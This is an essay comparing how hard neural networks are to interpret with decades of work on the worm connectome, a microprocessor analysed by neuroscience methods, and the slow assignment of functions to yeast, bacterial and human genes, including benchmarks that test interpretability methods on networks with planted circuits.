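The model predicted the responses 92 per cent as well as a repeat of the experiment did. When the researchers scrambled the wiring but kept the same number of connections, the model did much worse. Adding connections beyond those in the connectome didn't help. The model also predicted responses between neurons with no direct connection, by passing signals through several others.

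The true wiring did surprisingly well here after doing so badly a year earlier. The two studies measured success differently, which partly explains the contrast. Worms vary a great deal in how they respond, and a model's R<sup>2</sup> falls if it fails to predict this variation, whereas the 92 per cent figure allows for it. If the responses of one group of worms had a correlation of only 0.5 with those of another, a model could reach 92 per cent with a correlation of 0.46. The earlier fit also relied on simplifying assumptions that may have lowered its score.

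Extrasynaptic signals may therefore matter less overall than the 2023 results suggested. Creamer told The Transmitter that they could still be very important for particular pairs of neurons, and that variation between worms could be hiding some of their effect. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the work, called it a potentially significant advance but said that the source of the causal influence is hidden inside the model. To give a causal account, researchers still have to work out which paths through the table produce a given response.

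Even so, this model predicts only one kind of response, and it came 38 years after the map. Biologists lacked the necessary instruments for most of that time. The fluorescent markers that most laboratories now use to see neurons fire date from 2013 to 2015, and the colour code for identifying cells dates from 2021. The model followed within about a year after Leifer's laboratory published its recordings.

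No model yet predicts the behaviour of the whole worm. In *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, Morrison and Young (2025) model 15 neurons that control whether the worm crawls forwards or backwards, and their model reproduces the seemingly random switches between the two. But they had to fit the signs and strengths of its synaptic connections, and they fed in recordings from 112 other neurons instead of simulating them. They also left out two types of neuron strongly associated with movement, because the recordings they used didn't include them.

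### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

Even if a simulated worm crawled like a real one, the simulation could still be wrong. Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *The digital sphinx* by connecting a simulated worm's nervous system to a simulated fruit fly's body. They randomly connected 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's sensory neurons. They then trained an artificial neural network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's six legs, rewarding it for matching recordings of real flies. The hybrid walked very realistically.

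Worms have no legs, and a fly has more leg motor neurons than a worm has neurons. The hybrid could walk because the added network did all the learning. Brunton and colleagues conclude that a model can reproduce an animal's behaviour without resembling the animal internally. They were criticising a growing field in which some people call such models brain "uploads". One reviewer named Eon Systems, a company that had made this claim about a fly.

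They also think a randomly connected network would have done just as well as the worm's, but they didn't test this. A reviewer asked them to try random and scrambled wiring. Another pointed out that worms also move rhythmically, so the added network may have been exploiting a real rhythm in the worm's circuits. Without the wiring tests, nobody can tell whether the worm's wiring contributed anything. The Princeton model is more convincing because its makers tested scrambled wiring and predicted the activity of individual neurons in new animals.

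Interpretability researchers build stand-ins for parts of language models, and these need a similar check. Anthropic's researchers ran such a check when they swapped Texas for California in the original model.

### What the fly has added

In October 2024, a consortium from 127 institutions published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. Philip Shiu, a member of the project, built a simple model from the wiring and activated its sugar-sensing neurons. The model correctly predicted activity in the neurons that extend the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube. Asterisk reports that within about a year, others had used the model to predict activity involved in grooming and movement.

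In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues built a network with the measured wiring of 64 types of cell that help flies see motion. They didn't know the properties of the individual cells, so they estimated them by training the network to detect motion. The trained network predicted the activity of real neurons. So a good guess about a circuit's purpose can make up for some missing measurements, but this approach helps much less where biologists don't know the purpose.

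The fly's map has the same gaps as the worm's. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* notes that the map shows the paths by which neurons can affect each other but not how strong those effects are, and proposes to measure their strength by stimulating neurons at random with light. The Transmitter adds that some cells in the fly's visual system don't respond as the connectome predicts. Still, researchers quickly built useful computer models from the fly's map, probably in large part because they already had fast computers, machine learning and decades of experiments on fly behaviour when it arrived.

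### What a network's weights supply

A neural network's weights and program supply nearly everything that the worm's map leaves out, including the sign of each connection and the order in which the units act. Units can influence one another only through operations that the program lists. The routes that information takes through a language model change with the text, somewhat as neuromodulators change the circuits in a crab's stomach, but researchers can record those routes too, as Olah's list of advantages implies.

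Interpretability researchers can also run the network they study, whereas worm researchers have wanted a faithful simulation of their animal since the 1990s. Most of the worm's forty years therefore went on a problem that neural networks don't have. This makes the worm weak evidence that networks will take decades to explain, and it mainly shows how much missing data can slow research.

Nobody has ever had complete data for a worm, so the worm's case doesn't show that complete data would be easy to interpret. The Princeton results suggest that interpretation was part of the difficulty. The connectome already contained the indirect paths that carry many of the signals, but researchers couldn't tell from the map alone which ones mattered. Chalfie's quick success shows only that a short path can be interpreted.

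Some researchers now want to collect the rest of the data. In *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, Haspel, Baker and colleagues (2023) propose measuring how each neuron's output depends on its inputs. They estimate that one automated set-up could process about 50,000 worms a year, enough to test all roughly 90,000 pairs of neurons. They would call the project a success if the simulation reproduced crawling, feeding, egg-laying and the worm's other basic behaviours, including how much these vary between individuals. They leave out learning because it takes too long to study this way. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* makes a similar proposal but would collect the wiring, the molecules and the activity from the same worms, since existing measurements come from different worms.

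Haspel and colleagues write that data was "the limiting factor all along". They are asking for support to collect more of it, which gives them an interest in that conclusion, but their project would also provide a way to test it. If their simulation correctly predicts how real worms react in situations it was not built from, researchers could choose behaviours that nobody can explain today, such as how a worm decides whether to stay on a patch of food or look for another. They could then time how long it takes someone to state the steps and correctly predict what new interventions will do in living worms.

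If most such behaviours took a year or two to explain, then missing data was the main obstacle, and the worm would support the optimists, though a large language model would still be far bigger than the worm's nervous system. But if researchers could silence any simulated neuron and, ten years later, could still explain little beyond reflexes, then even complete data on 302 neurons is hard to interpret, and the worm would support the pessimists much more strongly than it does now.

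## Testing the methods on a microprocessor

Researchers can use a machine to test whether they would recognise the right explanation of a system if they had perfect access to it, because the machine's designers already know how it works. They can't run this test on a worm because nobody has complete data on one. In 2002 the molecular biologist Yuri Lazebnik proposed a thought experiment along these lines in his essay "Can a biologist fix a radio?"

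An engineer who wanted to understand a radio would trace its components and draw a circuit diagram. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, retells Lazebnik's story of a biologist who instead gets a hundred radios, snips one transistor out of each and sees what happens. If the radios buzz, the biologist reports that the transistor is necessary for normal sound. Lazebnik also imagined biologists shooting metal particles at identical radios and matching the damaged parts to the faults. They would end up with a long list of parts and what goes wrong without them, but they still couldn't repair a radio, which was his test of understanding. He wanted biologists to reason about cells in a more formal language, as Faeder (2011) recalls in *Toward a comprehensive language for biological systems*.

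Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, actually ran a harder version of the test. They used the methods neuroscientists use on brains to analyse the MOS 6502, a 1975 chip that powered the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, Atari's games console.

### A chip with nothing hidden

The 6502 has 3,510 transistors, which are electrical switches. An earlier team had dissolved the casing of several chips in hot acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out every connection. Their wiring diagram let researchers simulate the state of every switch and wire exactly. The simulation produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second.

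Jonas and Kording treated the chip's transistors as neurons, and treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its behaviours. The simulation ran the games too slowly for anyone to play them, so they recorded ten seconds of each game starting up.

They knew what a good explanation would look like. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two registers (small stores inside the chip). Then it reads the next instruction. The part that adds is made of logic gates, each of which is made of a few transistors. Most computer science students learn this as undergraduates.

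Jonas and Kording therefore began with a complete parts list and a predictive model, since the simulation can run games that played no part in building it. They wanted to know whether standard methods would lead from these to a causal account.

### Sorting the parts and breaking them

One method sorts transistors by their connections, much as biologists sort neurons into types. In one region of the chip, the groups it found included transistors that store a value, others that mostly reverse a signal, and others that control the registers. These groups reflect real differences in how the chip uses its transistors. But the transistors are all physically the same type, and the groups don't explain how the chip carries out an instruction.

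Jonas and Kording also damaged each transistor in turn by jamming it on, and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. Damaging any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while damaging any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 each stopped one or two games when damaged, and about half of them stopped just one. Someone who knew nothing else about the chip might wrongly conclude that a transistor whose damage stopped only Donkey Kong was specialized for that game.

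A one-bit adder shows why this would be an illusion. It adds two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and outputs two digits. The sum digit is 1 if exactly one input is 1. The carry digit, which counts as 2 in the total, is 1 only if both inputs are 1. Suppose a jammed transistor makes the carry equal B, whatever A is.

| A | B | Correct total | Total with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
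| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The damaged adder gets only one of the four sums wrong. If only Donkey Kong needs that sum while starting up, jamming the transistor will stop only Donkey Kong. But the transistor helps with addition, and jamming it could stop any other game that needed the same sum. Some of the 1,565 apparently useless transistors may also be useful, because a game might need them only after the first frame.

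### Recording all the activity

Neuroscientists often describe a cell by its tuning curve, a graph of how strongly it fires in response to different stimuli. Jonas and Kording counted how often each transistor switched on and compared this with the brightness of the last pixel drawn. A few transistors seemed strongly tuned to particular brightnesses, but none of the five they illustrate is directly involved in setting the brightness. The tuning probably arose because the picture and the computation both change from one stage of the game to the next.

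They then looked for correlations in a sample of 64 transistors. Most pairs were almost uncorrelated, which suggests that the transistors work independently, but a model that assumed independence was badly wrong about how many would switch on together. Neuroscientists have also found weak correlations between pairs of real neurons whose joint activity an independent model fails to predict, and they often hope to learn from this how neurons interact. The chip produces the same pattern, although its transistors interact in very simple ways.

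Jonas and Kording averaged the activity across patches of the chip, roughly as a brain scanner averages over many neurons. They found rhythms that differed between regions and looked a lot like brain waves. These rhythms are by-products of the computation and reveal little about how information flows.

Another method, Granger causality, tests whether adding one signal's past to a second signal's own past improves predictions of the second signal. It correctly indicated that the decoder influences the chip's status bits and that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations. But it also indicated communication between two independent parts of the decoder when the chip ran Donkey Kong, and it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers when the chip ran Pitfall. A researcher who didn't already know how the chip works couldn't have told which of these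 results to believe.

Finally, Jonas and Kording summarised the activity of all 3,510 transistors as a mixture of six underlying patterns, a number they chose because it gave the most interpretable results. Some patterns closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed whether the chip was reading from or writing to memory. These signals are real and important, but knowing that a chip has a clock doesn't explain how it adds. Interpretability researchers who split a network's activations into features and label each one could similarly find real signals without explaining how the network computes.

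### Was it a fair test?

Jonas presented the work at a workshop in 2015. According to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, some of the audience told him they'd had the same idea years earlier, while others accused him of attacking a straw man. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Brains respond variably, have spare circuits that can compensate for damage, and rewire themselves as they learn. They also evolved, whereas a small team designed the 6502.

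Most of these differences should make the chip easier to understand. It has one kind of transistor, no randomness and no ability to rewire itself around damage. Schultz (2023), in *mSphere of Influence*, points out that a radio, unlike a cell, comes with an instruction manual, but the manual is also why a radio or a chip can serve as a test.

Sejnowski's point that a chip's software is separate from its hardware is harder to answer. Everything specific to Donkey Kong is in the game's code, and Jonas and Kording studied only the chip. A brain or a trained network contains what it has learned, so some of its units may specialise in one subject, as the curve detectors in InceptionV1 do. Jonas and Kording allow that tuning curves are arguably more justified in brains, because brain areas are more specialised than areas of the chip.

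Jonas and Kording also describe their use of the methods as naive. They applied each one to whatever the chip happened to be doing as it ran the games, without a hypothesis about how it works. Good experimenters start with a hypothesis. Chalfie, for example, used the worm's wiring to predict which neurons a reflex needed before he destroyed them. Jonas and Kording accept that better theories would have helped, and that they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them.

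The most important objection is that Jonas and Kording didn't run any simple test programs. They concede that damaging transistors would have taught them more if the chip had been repeating a single operation. A researcher who could choose the inputs to the damaged adder would need only four sums to find the fault. Jonas and Kording used whole games because biologists can rarely get an animal to perform one computation in isolation. Network researchers can come much closer to isolating one, for instance by comparing a model's activations on two prompts that differ by a single word. The chip study is therefore a good reason to distrust methods that only break parts or record activity during ordinary behaviour, but a much weaker reason to distrust controlled experiments.

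Kamoun (2017) replies to Lazebnik differently in *Can a biologist fix a smartphone?*, arguing that biologists can "hack" an organism by editing its genome without understanding it deeply. This is much like the case for partial understanding of neural networks. Kamoun doesn't dispute that breaking parts is a poor way to explain a system.

### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found apparently significant activity in its brain. They had tested many small regions without correcting for the chance that some would appear active by luck. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) collects similar failures from AI. In earlier studies, probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit-finding methods all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

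Their own example uses BERT, a language model from 2018, with its weights randomised. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and trained a simple classifier on the activations. The classifier could tell positive reviews from negative ones better than chance, even though the network had learned nothing. This is possible because even random weights turn different words into different activations, so the classifier can learn which activations go with words like "awful".

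Méloux and colleagues propose to run the same analysis on the trained network and on many randomised copies. If B is the number of copies and k is the number that score at least as well as the trained network, the probability of doing this well by chance is estimated as

p = (1 + k) / (1 + B)

The test used 20 random copies of the network, so the trained network had to beat all of them to get below the usual threshold of 0.05 (1/21 is about 0.048, and 2/21 is about 0.095). A classifier could use any layer of the trained BERT to predict better than chance whether a review was positive, but no layer passed the new test. When the classifier had to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers passed. With so few copies, a single random one that scores well by chance can make a real effect fail the test, so the first result doesn't prove that BERT learned nothing about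 sentiment.

Méloux and colleagues consider this test a very low bar, because several incompatible explanations can pass it. Suppose a network can reach its answer by either of two routes, A and B. A researcher who keeps only A still gets the right answer, and so does one who keeps only B. Each has found a circuit that seems to explain the behaviour, and more recordings won't show which of them is right. To deal with this, Méloux and colleagues score an explanation e by its average error over a set of questions q:

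L(e) = average over q of D(the network's answer to q, the answer e predicts)

Here D measures how far apart the two answers are. The questions can include what would happen if a part were removed. If two explanations tie for the lowest score, researchers need different questions rather than more data. In the example, asking what happens without A would expose the mistake in the first researcher's explanation, because the network would still work.

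Hu and colleagues describe an experiment in which neuroscientists solved a problem like this in mice. While a mouse waits to make a movement, activity in both halves of its brain predicts which movement it will make. When the experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity didn't recover before the wait was over. Apparently either half could hold the plan and restore it in the other, which the experimenters couldn't have learned by silencing only one half.

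Hu and colleagues also advise researchers to treat their choice of what to study, whether neurons, features or circuits, as a hypothesis that might be wrong. This advice would have helped with the 6502, where most of the methods examined single transistors and the useful unit was often something larger, such as an adder. Hu and colleagues support their principles with examples from past research, but they don't test whether people who follow the principles find the right mechanism more often.

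### Networks with known answers

Jonas and Kording wanted neuroscientists to test their methods on a chip before trusting them on a brain. Interpretability researchers can go further and build networks whose mechanisms they know. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides 86 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, each with a known circuit deliberately built in.

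Existing software can turn a short program directly into a transformer's weights, but the resulting network is unrealistic because most of its weights are zero. Gupta and colleagues instead trained networks to carry out the steps of a program in chosen components. During training, they repeatedly took a component's activation on one input and inserted it while the network processed another. They trained the network to change its output exactly as the program's would if they had assigned a step to that component, and to keep its output the same otherwise.

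They tested five ways of finding circuits on 16 of these networks. ACDC, which intervenes on connections to see which ones matter, did significantly better than three of the others. It was statistically tied with the fourth, which estimates each connection's effect from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. Earlier comparisons, mostly on circuits worked out by hand, had found little difference between ACDC and one of the three methods it outperformed here.

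The results call for some caution because training left the networks with unusually small gradients, which may have disadvantaged some of ACDC's rivals. Each network also performs only one simple task. Gupta and colleagues see the benchmark as a minimum standard because they think a method that can't find the right circuit in these networks won't explain a leading language model either.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, tested methods on a planted circuit of this kind and on four ordinary language models. The most direct method measures the effect of changing each connection separately. On the planted circuit it scored 0.28, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing should give about 0.5, so it tended to rank false connections above true ones. The best method scored 0.81. Yet the direct method was among the best on GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues suspect that they gave it too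 few examples, which they limited because it is slow to run. They add that, because it tests each connection alone, it may miss what several do together. Damaging transistors one at a time has the same weakness.

Mueller and colleagues also tried to find particular steps in a calculation. Someone who adds 17 and 25 on paper carries a one from the units to the tens. If a model stores that carry, a researcher should be able to replace it with the carry from 30 + 47, which is zero, and get 32 instead of 42. In Gemma 2, a small Google model, the methods did no better than chance. With the best method, Meta's Llama 3.1 gave the predicted answer 66 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent when the entire activation was swapped. Mueller and colleagues call this only faint signs of success.

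Nobody planted a carry in these models. The methods may have missed a carry that the models learned, or the models may add in some other way, as the network that learned clock arithmetic used a method no person would choose. Researchers can't tell which is true from the score alone, so planted mechanisms are useful.

The methods did much better on multiple-choice questions. In Gemma 2, the best method could locate the model's record of which option was correct and change it with the predicted result 96 per cent of the time. This method, which also gave the best results overall, requires researchers to write down the algorithm they think the model follows and then train the method to find one of its variables. Sparse autoencoders, whose features researchers find without any such hypothesis, worked no better than the model's ordinary units. Like Jonas and Kording's remark about adders, this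 suggests that knowing what to look for helps a great deal.

### Faster data and slower ideas

Jonas and Kording's study shows that more data needn't shorten the time it takes to understand a system if researchers are using the wrong methods. It can't provide an estimate in years, because Jonas and Kording already knew how the chip worked and didn't spend months refining their experiments, as someone trying to find out would.

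Suppose a field needs ten years to collect its data and another ten to invent a way of interpreting them. If better access makes only data collection fifty times faster, the total falls from 20 years to 10.2. If it made both stages fifty times faster, the total would be about five months. To the extent that interpretability is short of methods rather than data, this supports the pessimists' claim that access speeds up research only moderately.

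However, interpretability researchers can discover much sooner that a method doesn't work, because they can test it on networks with planted circuits, whereas neuroscientists have no brain whose workings they already know. Gupta and colleagues usually trained each of their networks in one to eight hours on a single graphics processor. How much time this saves depends on whether the methods that find planted circuits in small networks also work on large language models, where nobody yet knows the right answer.

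## From genome sequence to gene function

The microprocessor study involved two researchers and a chip that other people already understood. Genetics gives a better idea of what happens when thousands of laboratories spend decades studying the parts of a system nobody designed. Biologists finished sequencing the baker's yeast genome in 1996. *Why are there still over 1,000 uncharacterized yeast genes?* (Peña-Castillo and Hughes, 2007) pointed out that yeast researchers by then outnumbered yeast genes, yet over 1,000 of the roughly 6,000 genes were still uncharacterized.

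### What counts as knowing a gene's function

A genome is an organism's complete DNA, a sequence written in four chemical letters. A gene is a stretch of that sequence, and most genes contain the instructions for building a protein. Proteins are folded chains of amino acids that do most of a cell's work, such as speeding up reactions, carrying substances through membranes and switching other genes on or off. Once biologists have sequenced a genome, they can use software to list most of its genes, because they already know the genetic code that relates DNA letters to amino acids.

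The function of a gene can mean its protein's biochemical activity, its role in the cell or its effect on the organism. Knowing that a protein is a kinase, which attaches phosphate groups to other molecules, reveals about as much as knowing that part of a heating system is a valve. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Wood, Lock and colleagues (2019) explain that such a label becomes informative only when someone deletes the gene and finds, say, that the cell can no longer divide its nucleus properly when it makes reproductive cells. They count a gene as known only if biologists can assign it to a process as specific as DNA replication, and they consider "metabolism" too vague.

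The number of genes with a known function in the bacterium *E. coli* depends heavily on the definition of "known". In *The y-ome defines the 35% of Escherichia coli genes*, Ghatak, King and colleagues (2019) required experimental evidence of how each gene produces its effects. If a gene switches other genes on or off, for instance, biologists have to know which genes it controls and whether it switches each one on or off. By this standard, 1,600 of 4,623 genes lacked a known function. In a database called COMBREX, which also accepted predictions, only 63 of 4,182 protein-coding genes, or about 2 per cent, lacked one.

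Five years later, *Revisiting the y-ome of Escherichia coli* (Moore, Caspi and colleagues, 2024) put the uncharacterised share at 15.5 per cent, or 738 genes, down from 35 per cent. This drop makes biologists' progress look faster than it was, because most of it came from a new category, "partially characterized", which took in about half of the genes that had previously counted as unexplained.

### Yeast and the long tail

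When biologists sequenced the first yeast chromosome in 1992, they found five times as many new genes as they had already mapped on it. They had generally assumed that few were left to discover. The full genome sequence in 1996 confirmed that they knew nothing about the activity or role of more than half the genes.

At first, biologists worked out the functions of yeast genes quickly. Maher, in *Yeast*, describes a half-joking forecast by Mark Johnston, then president of the Genetics Society of America. The number of genes with known functions had risen in almost a straight line to 4,679, and Johnston predicted that if the trend continued, all 6,000 would be known by 1 April 2007, "give or take 8.37 days". On 20 March 2007, twelve days before that date, Peña-Castillo and Hughes downloaded a list of genes that were still uncharacterised, and it had more than 1,000 entries.

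They themselves forecast that the list of functions would be almost complete by about 2020. *Did the early full genome sequencing of yeast boost gene function discovery?* (Tantoso, Eisenhaber and colleagues, 2023) reports that this forecast failed too. In June 2023 the main yeast database still described 932 genes as coding for a protein of unknown function.

The number of unexplained genes fell steeply for about a decade and then almost levelled off. Wood and colleagues found that the share of baker's yeast genes with a known role rose only from 77 to 82 per cent in the decade to 2018. In fission yeast, a distant relative that is also intensively studied, it rose from 80 to 84 per cent. *PomBase in 2026*, an update on the fission yeast database, reports 616 genes of unknown role in December 2025, down from 676 in 2018. This small fall is uncertain, because the two counts use slightly different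 lists of roles and the number of genes with a known role barely changed, from 4,393 to 4,395.

Tantoso and colleagues measured progress by the amount of research on each yeast gene. If an article mentioned one gene three times and another once, they credited the first with three-quarters of an article and the second with a quarter. They found that 235 genes, less than 4 per cent of the total, accounted for about 45 per cent of the yeast literature, while 640 genes had no articles. In the late 1990s about 300 genes a year appeared in the literature for the first time, but by the early 2020s only about 30 did. They estimate that at current rates, completing the list of gene functions will take about another 50 years.

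The drop from 300 to 30 is less serious than it sounds, because researchers had already mentioned about 90 per cent of yeast genes at least once by 2023, so few were left to mention for the first time. The 50-year estimate also extrapolates from recent trends, as did the two estimates that failed, although those were too optimistic.

In the same study, a gene took between six and seven years on average after its first mention to accumulate the equivalent of one full article. This held both for genes first mentioned after 2000, when biologists could measure thousands of genes at once, and for those first mentioned decades earlier. Tantoso and colleagues conclude that this first step depends more on ingenious ideas than on technology. Later steps did get faster. Genes first mentioned since 1965 took about 20 years to reach the equivalent of ten articles, and those first mentioned since 2000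 took about 14.

That speed-up is probably exaggerated. A gene first mentioned in 2000 had only 22 years to reach ten articles before the data ended, so the average leaves out genes that took longer. Leaving unexplained organisms out of a forecast is the same error. The six or seven years for the first step may also be too low for this reason.

All these counts measure how complete the list of gene functions is, but biologists can explain what causes one behaviour without a complete list. By the early 1970s, long before the yeast genome was sequenced, Leland Hartwell had used mutants to identify many of the genes that control how yeast cells divide. The counts are therefore much better evidence about how long the last fifth of the genes will take than about how long the first useful explanations took.

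### The smallest cell

Yeast may have too many genes, some of which hardly matter. To find out how far they could simplify a cell, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute in the United States synthesized the 901-gene genome of Mycoplasma mycoides, a bacterium that infects goats. They then tried to remove every gene the cell could do without.

The researchers' first design, based on what biologists already knew about each gene, didn't produce a living cell, according to the review *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering*. They then inserted pieces of DNA at random to disrupt genes and recorded which disruptions the cells survived. They used the results to build JCVI-syn3.0, published in 2016, which has 473 genes and still has the smallest genome of any bacterium that can grow by itself in a rich broth. Its population doubles in about three hours, compared with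 one hour for the original bacterium.

The researchers had written every letter of this genome, and nearly every gene in it was necessary for normal growth. But they couldn't give a specific function for 149 of the 473 genes, or 31 per cent, according to *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell*. They knew something general about 84 of these, such as the type of reaction a protein speeds up, and nothing about what the other 65 or so did.

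Ten years later the list is shorter. Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0*, began with 56 proteins that still had no informative description. They compared the proteins' sequences, and the shapes predicted by Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, with those of known proteins. This let them predict functions for 16, including several that probably carry substances through the cell membrane, and left about 40 with no prediction.

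Even the 16 predictions don't always explain why the cell needs the gene. One essential protein resembles a bacterial toxin, but all four amino acids the toxin needs to work are different, so it probably does something else. Another resembles an antitoxin, which protects a bacterium from a toxin of its own. In the original bacterium, deleting the antitoxin would presumably let the toxin kill the cell. The minimal cell no longer has the gene for the toxin, yet disrupting the antitoxin still slows its growth. Mushegian and colleagues suspect the protein has a second function. They found both resemblances by computer, but determining what the proteins do will require experiments.

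The minimal cell JCVI-syn3.0 dies without some of the genes whose functions are still unknown. So it isn't safe to ignore what remains unexplained, even though a yeast gene with no known function might not do anything important.

### The human genome

Two teams published drafts of the human genome in 2001. *A compendium of human gene functions derived from evolutionary modelling* reports that they could assign a known or predicted function to 40 per cent of the genes in one draft and 58 per cent in the other, and it raises the figure to 82 per cent. The drafts left out about 8 per cent of the DNA, mostly repetitive stretches that the teams couldn't piece together with the instruments of the time. Another consortium filled these gaps in 2022.

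A gene counts towards the new figure if even one of its characteristics is known, including functions inferred from related genes in other species. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* puts coverage at 68 per cent with experimental evidence alone. Biologists haven't even agreed on which human genes code for proteins. In *The state of the human coding gene catalogues*, Maquedano, Cerdán-Vélez and Tress (2025) compared the three main catalogues and found that 2,603 of 21,871 genes were listed as protein-coding in at least one but not all three.

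### Hard genes and neglected genes

The long tail of unexplained genes is weak evidence that the work gets much harder, unless biologists have seriously tried to explain those genes and failed.

There is good evidence that researchers neglect many genes. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) could predict how many articles and how much public funding each human gene had attracted from a few of its chemical, physical and biological properties and what people knew about related genes in animals. Wood and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that 70 per cent of research on human proteins concerned the 10 per cent of proteins that biologists knew about before the genome was sequenced.

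More data hasn't fixed this. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* found that experiments that test every gene at once often pick out little-known ones, but researchers tend to drop them when they write up the results. One practical reason, which Tantoso and colleagues point out, is that a young scientist's grant typically lasts no more than five years, and an obscure gene usually takes longer than that to accumulate its first full article's worth of research.

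The remaining genes also seem to be harder to explain than average. Biologists usually find out what a gene does by deleting it and looking for a change, but deleting many of the unexplained genes causes no visible change under normal laboratory conditions. Wood and colleagues found that, among fission yeast genes that also exist in other organisms, about 29 per cent of those with a known role are essential, compared with 4.4 per cent of those without one. They also cite an experiment on baker's yeast in which only 34 per cent of gene deletions affected growth under standard conditions. When the experimenters tried many different chemicals and environments, 97 per cent of deletions affected growth in at least one.

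Deleting a gene may have visible effects without revealing what the gene does, a problem that also arose with the chip's transistors. *Global analysis of the yeast knockout phenome* combines the results of many deletion experiments. In it, 527 of 688 uncharacterised yeast genes have at least ten strong effects when deleted, but only 46 have a pattern of effects distinctive enough to suggest what they do.

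Rocha, Jayaram and colleagues (2023), in *Functional unknomics*, tested whether neglected genes are worth studying. They built a database that scores every gene by how much is known about it, and picked very low-scoring genes found in both humans and fruit flies. They then reduced each gene's activity in flies using RNA interference, which makes a cell destroy the messages it copies from a chosen gene.

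Rocha and colleagues started with 358 genes, and for 162 of them most or all of the flies died. Other researchers then discovered that some flies in the collection the team was using carried the added DNA at a place where it was itself harmful. The team discarded these flies, which left 260 genes, of which 62 were still necessary for survival. They tested the other 198 for effects on fertility, wing growth, clumping of damaged proteins, climbing speed, and resistance to starvation and a toxic chemical. Of these, 59 affected at least one.

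So 121 of the 260 genes, or 47 per cent, appeared to do something important. The true share may be lower, because only four of seven effects held up when the team rechecked them by disrupting six of the genes with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Seven hand-picked results are too few to correct the total, but if the same proportion applied to the 59 genes, about 34 would remain.

Rocha and colleagues were right that these genes didn't deserve their neglect. At most a few dozen researchers studied them seriously, and many of the genes produced results. This makes the plateau near 80 per cent weaker evidence of difficulty than it first seems. But in most cases the screen showed an effect without an explanation, and some of the tests were laborious. For the survival tests, the team put at least 200 flies per gene in separate wells, about 40,000 flies for 198 genes, and photographed them every hour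 until they stopped moving.

### Simulating a cell before explaining it

Some biologists have built predictive models without waiting to learn what the remaining genes do. In 1995 biologists sequenced Mycoplasma genitalium, which has the smallest natural genome of any bacterium that grows by itself. In 2012 Markus Covert's group at Stanford University published a simulation of the bacterium's whole cell from one division to the next. The group split the cell's activity into 28 processes, such as copying DNA and making proteins, modelled each separately, and had the models exchange results at every simulated second.

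The whole-cell model came 17 years after the genome sequence, which is quick compared with the worm. However, it could include only what biologists already knew, so deleting a gene of unknown function has no effect on the simulated cell, even if it would kill the real one. Ghatak and colleagues expect unexplained genes to limit whole-cell models of E. coli for the same reason.

Zaida Luthey-Schulten's group at the University of Illinois has since simulated a version of the minimal cell with a few genes added back to help it grow. In 2022 the group modelled the cell's chemistry and the positions of its larger molecules for part of its life, and later extended the simulation to a complete cell cycle of about 100 minutes. The simulated cell grows and divides roughly when the real one does, although nobody knows what dozens of its genes are for. A model can therefore predict ordinary behaviour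 fairly well while leaving out parts the cell needs.

Only about 2 per cent of human DNA codes for proteins, and much of the rest affects when and where cells use their genes. AlphaGenome, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is a neural network trained on laboratory measurements of human and mouse cells. It takes up to a million letters of DNA and predicts what biologists would measure there, such as how actively each kind of cell copies a gene into RNA. To estimate the effect of a mutation, a researcher changes one letter and compares the new prediction with the original.

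The network is useful for finding mutations that might cause disease, but it isn't a predictive model in the sense used for the other cases, because nobody built it from known parts. It is closer to Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted where the planets would appear without explaining why they moved. A biologist who wants to know why a mutation has the predicted effect now has to explain both the cell and the network. But the network is much easier to experiment on, so studying it might teach researchers something about the cell.

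### Labels for features

Like geneticists with a sequenced genome, interpretability researchers have catalogued many parts but rarely know how they work together. They have described every neuron in some models and found tens of millions of features in others. A label such as "responds to mentions of the Titanic" describes what a feature reacts to, much as "kinase" describes what a protein resembles, but neither label describes what the rest of the system does with that part.

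The rule Ghatak and colleagues applied to genes would suit features well. A feature would count as explained only when researchers knew which other features it strengthens or weakens, and had confirmed this by intervening. By that standard, researchers would have explained only a tiny share of any large model, even if nearly every unit had an accurate label. The E. coli counts also suggest some caution about claims that most of a network is readable, because the unexplained share of the bacterium's genes could be 2 per cent or 35 per cent in the same year, depending on what counted as an explanation.

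Neural networks are easier to study than genes in some ways. Deleting a gene means breeding a new strain and waiting for it to grow, whereas silencing a unit takes a fraction of a second and leaves the original network unchanged. Neglect should also be less of a problem, because software can describe the ten-thousandth unit as readily as the first, and the work can continue without a grant or a promising result.

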